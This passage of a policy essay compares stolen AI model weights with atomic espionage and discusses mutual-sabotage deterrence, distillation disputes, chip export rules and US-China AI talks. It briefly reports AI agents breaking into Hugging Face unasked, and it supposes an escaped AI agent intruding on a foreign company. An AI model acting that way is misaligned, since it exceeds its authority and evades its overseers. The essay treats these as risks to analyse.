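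Theodore Hall acted on this reasoning when he contacted Soviet intelligence in the autumn of 1944. He was 19 and one of the youngest physicists at Los Alamos. In the 1990s he explained that he had feared what an American monopoly on atomic weapons might lead to, especially if a depression followed the war. He thought the United States might have used them against China around 1950 if the Soviets had not had the bomb, and he was willing to accept some credit for preventing it.

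John Earl Haynes and Harvey Klehr argue in *Venona* (1999) that without a Soviet atomic bomb, Stalin might not have approved North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950. A Soviet record of his talks with Kim Il Sung that spring partly supports this, as it lists the bomb among the reasons the Americans might stay out. It also lists the Communist victory in China, so the bomb probably wasn't decisive. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko argue in *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2008) that the discovery of Soviet atomic spying damaged the prospects for international control of atomic energy.

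In Hall's favour, the United States never used the bomb in Korea. But in 1950 the Soviet Union had perhaps five atomic bombs against about 300 American ones, and no good way of delivering them to American cities, so fear of retaliation can explain only part of America's restraint. The United States also hadn't attacked the Soviet Union during its four years of monopoly. Hall wasn't the only spy, and historians disagree about how much time the spies saved the Soviet Union. He may have been right that a monopoly was dangerous, but it is hard to show that he made the world safer by shortening the American one.

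### When parity deters

Nuclear parity did eventually deter the United States and the Soviet Union, at least in the sense that they never fought each other directly. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, who was unusually optimistic about nuclear weapons, set out three requirements for deterrence. Part of each side's force must seem able to survive an attack and strike back. The force's survival must not depend on firing at the first warning, which might be false. And nobody should be able to fire the weapons by accident or without authority.

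The nuclear balance had other helpful features, which the table adds.

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | AI systems after a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the force survives a first strike | Submarines at sea are hard to find | Copies of the weights survive easily, but the data centres that run them may not |
| Leaders can wait before responding | Yes, if enough weapons would survive | Unclear, since automated attacks may move faster than officials can |
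| The weapon stays under control | Mostly, despite some close calls | Doubtful, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being asked |
| Each side knows what the other has | Tests and satellites reveal a good deal | The captor has reason to hide its copy |
| A smaller force is enough | A few bombs can destroy a few cities | A better model on more chips may defeat a weaker one |
| Parity lasts | For decades | Perhaps for months, until the owner's next model |

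Only the first condition clearly holds even in part. The condition about smaller forces may matter most. China could deter the United States with fewer bombs than the United States had, but a state that captures a model and has a hundredth of the owner's chips can run only about a hundredth as many copies of it. If the two sides use their copies to attack and defend computer networks, that difference could decide the outcome.

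The United States, Russia and China could still destroy one another with nuclear weapons even if one of them had much better AI. An AI monopoly would be decisive in Hall's sense only if it let the owner find and disable the others' nuclear forces, or reliably stop their missiles. A rival would then have a strong reason to steal the system, and the theft might restore deterrence. Otherwise, most of the deterrence would come from weapons that both sides already have.

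### The proposal to deter by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggest in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that deterrence could work before anyone has superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. They call the idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state that builds superintelligence may be able to dominate its rivals, and that everyone may suffer if it loses control of the system. Its rivals therefore have good reason to stop the project, and they can, because large data centres are vulnerable to attack. A state that expects its rivals to do this has little to gain from trying to build superintelligence.

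In order of increasing severity, rivals could spy on the project, secretly corrupt a training run, openly launch cyberattacks on its computers or power supply, or bomb it. "Superintelligence Strategy" describes this as a situation that may soon exist between major powers, and says it is not calling for attacks.

Espionage matters here mainly as a source of warning. A state can't threaten a project it doesn't know about, and if it overestimates the project it may attack for no good reason. Good spying would reveal a real bid for dominance, and might reassure a nervous rival if there was none. But an intruder who can read a company's research reports may also be able to copy its model or sabotage its training, so an owner that finds the intruder has to guess his purpose.

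A state that could copy the leader's model at will might not need sabotage, because it could wait for the leader to pay for the training and then take the result. This might work as long as a delay of a few months is tolerable. It would fail if the leader's system could secure a lasting advantage within those months, the case that most worries Hendrycks and his co-authors.

Critics doubt that states could observe rivals' AI projects well enough for the threats to work. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that a state might watch a rival's data centres closely and still miss an advance in algorithms. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence doesn't require perfect information, and that large AI projects are hard to hide from foreign intelligence services. Their reply is stronger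 for a project that needs a huge new data centre than for one that depends on a training method known to only a few people.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney raise a different problem in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI research moves gradually, so it isn't obvious when a government should risk a war to stop it. Supporters of MAIM can answer that rivals could agree on a line in advance, such as AI systems that improve themselves without human involvement. That would help, but companies already use AI for a good deal of their research, so rivals could easily disagree about whether one of them had crossed the line.

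*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that the threats may become more dangerous as security improves. If AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, a rival could threaten them only with missiles, which would be much less stable. The measures in RAND's highest security levels that would keep a foreign intelligence service from stealing a model would also keep it from watching the project or quietly disrupting it. Governments could agree to inspections that would replace some of the spying, but both sides would have to let foreigners near their most valuable secrets.

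A successful theft also weakens MAIM. The threatened state could bomb the captor's largest data centre, but a copy of the weights might survive elsewhere.

### Using the prize without revealing the theft

A state that captures a model can't use it to deter others unless they know it has the model. If it reveals the model, the owner will look for the leak, tighten its security and perhaps retaliate, and the state may lose its chance to capture the next one. Britain faced a similar risk in revealing that it could read Enigma messages, but it never needed Germany to know.

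The Soviet Union's first atomic test, in August 1949, proved that it had a bomb but did not reveal where the design had come from. The Soviet Union did not announce the test. After American aircraft collected radioactive traces of it, the Soviet news agency talked about blasting for construction work and claimed that the atomic secret was long out. The Americans identified the spy Klaus Fuchs by decrypting Soviet cables.

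A captor might use the stolen model to train one with a different architecture, then present the new model as its own work. The owner could still look for traces of the original model. Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, has said that the Chinese model Kimi sometimes identifies itself as Claude, according to UDN's *美財長：中國AI模型Kimi蒸餾洩漏解放軍武器計畫*. This is weak evidence even of distillation, because a model can learn to say this from text on the public web. Moonshot, Kimi's developer, denies that Kimi K3's improvements came from distillation and credits changes to the architecture.

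Bessent also claimed that Kimi had sent Chinese military weapons plans to Anthropic. UDN gives no evidence for this. It could conceivably happen if a Chinese service passed its users' questions to Claude to collect the answers, because the questions would reach an American company's servers. Someone who stole the weights and ran them on their own servers would avoid this exposure.

### What the owner can do after it finds out

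The owner can't take the model back, but it can make the copy less valuable by releasing a better model and retraining the systems it already has in service. It can also change its service to make distillation harder. For example, Anthropic introduced a "preserved thinking" function that stops users from editing a conversation's history, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning, as Zhou (2026) explains in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

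Sanctions could target the companies that benefit. Zhou notes that by mid-October 2026 the United States hadn't put any Chinese developer on its Entity List for distillation. The list restricts exports to the companies it names. The United States has done more to limit Chinese companies' access to computing power. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing to Chinese companies. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), some operators already providing the service must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue.

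The early effects seem considerable. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* relies on unnamed people familiar with the companies. One said that better safeguards against distillation had helped delay GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion weights from the Chinese company Z.ai, and that the chip rule could push it into 2027. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. But Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in the meantime, and Moonshot is looking for computing power in Europe.

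Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that limits on distillation mostly affect post-training, and therefore the updates between major models, while limits on computing power affect the large training runs that produce new flagship models. Chip restrictions would also limit what a state could do with stolen model weights, and a government can impose them without proving who stole what.

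Prosecution requires evidence and a defendant who can be brought to court. The United States could try Linwei Ding because he was in California. In 2014 it charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, but none has stood trial. Evidence can be a problem even when the suspect is in the country. The FBI questioned Theodore Hall in 1951 but never charged him, largely because the case rested on decrypted Soviet cables that the government wanted to keep secret.

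Retaliation by cyberattack would be faster, but it could leave the owner in a weaker legal position than the thief. Under international law, a state may respond with an otherwise unlawful act only if its own rights have been breached. If copying weights remotely breaches no rule, as most of the *Tallinn Manual* experts would hold, an owner that wrecked the captor's data centre in response would be breaking the law, while the captor would not have. Trade restrictions usually avoid this problem, but they can still lead to escalation. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that in September 2026 China's commerce ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies.

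### What the American-Chinese talks have covered

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but the public accounts of the talks don't mention stolen models. Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York in September 2026 and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, days later, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November.

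The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) lists what Bessent said on 10 November he expected from it: an exchange of methods for testing models before release, a commitment to human judgment, and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen later that month, Bessent told CNBC that both presidents wanted people involved in any major military decision that uses AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) adds that they didn't discuss the spying allegations surrounding Jensen Huang, the former head of the chip maker Nvidia. Trump also announced "joint guardrails", but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would be.

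A lack of American interest doesn't explain this silence. Bessent told Congress in September that "distill" was "a polite scientific word for steal", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. China has started to argue that a ban on distillation would itself be an unfair trading practice. The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) notes that a compromise would require both sides to agree on which kinds of distillation are improper and how to gather evidence and confirm a violation.

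The incident channel might help indirectly. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that one likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. If an escaped Chinese agent entered an American AI company, a prompt warning from Beijing could keep Washington from treating the intrusion as an attempt to steal a model. Washington would still have to decide whether to believe the warning, because a government that had ordered a theft could offer the same explanation.
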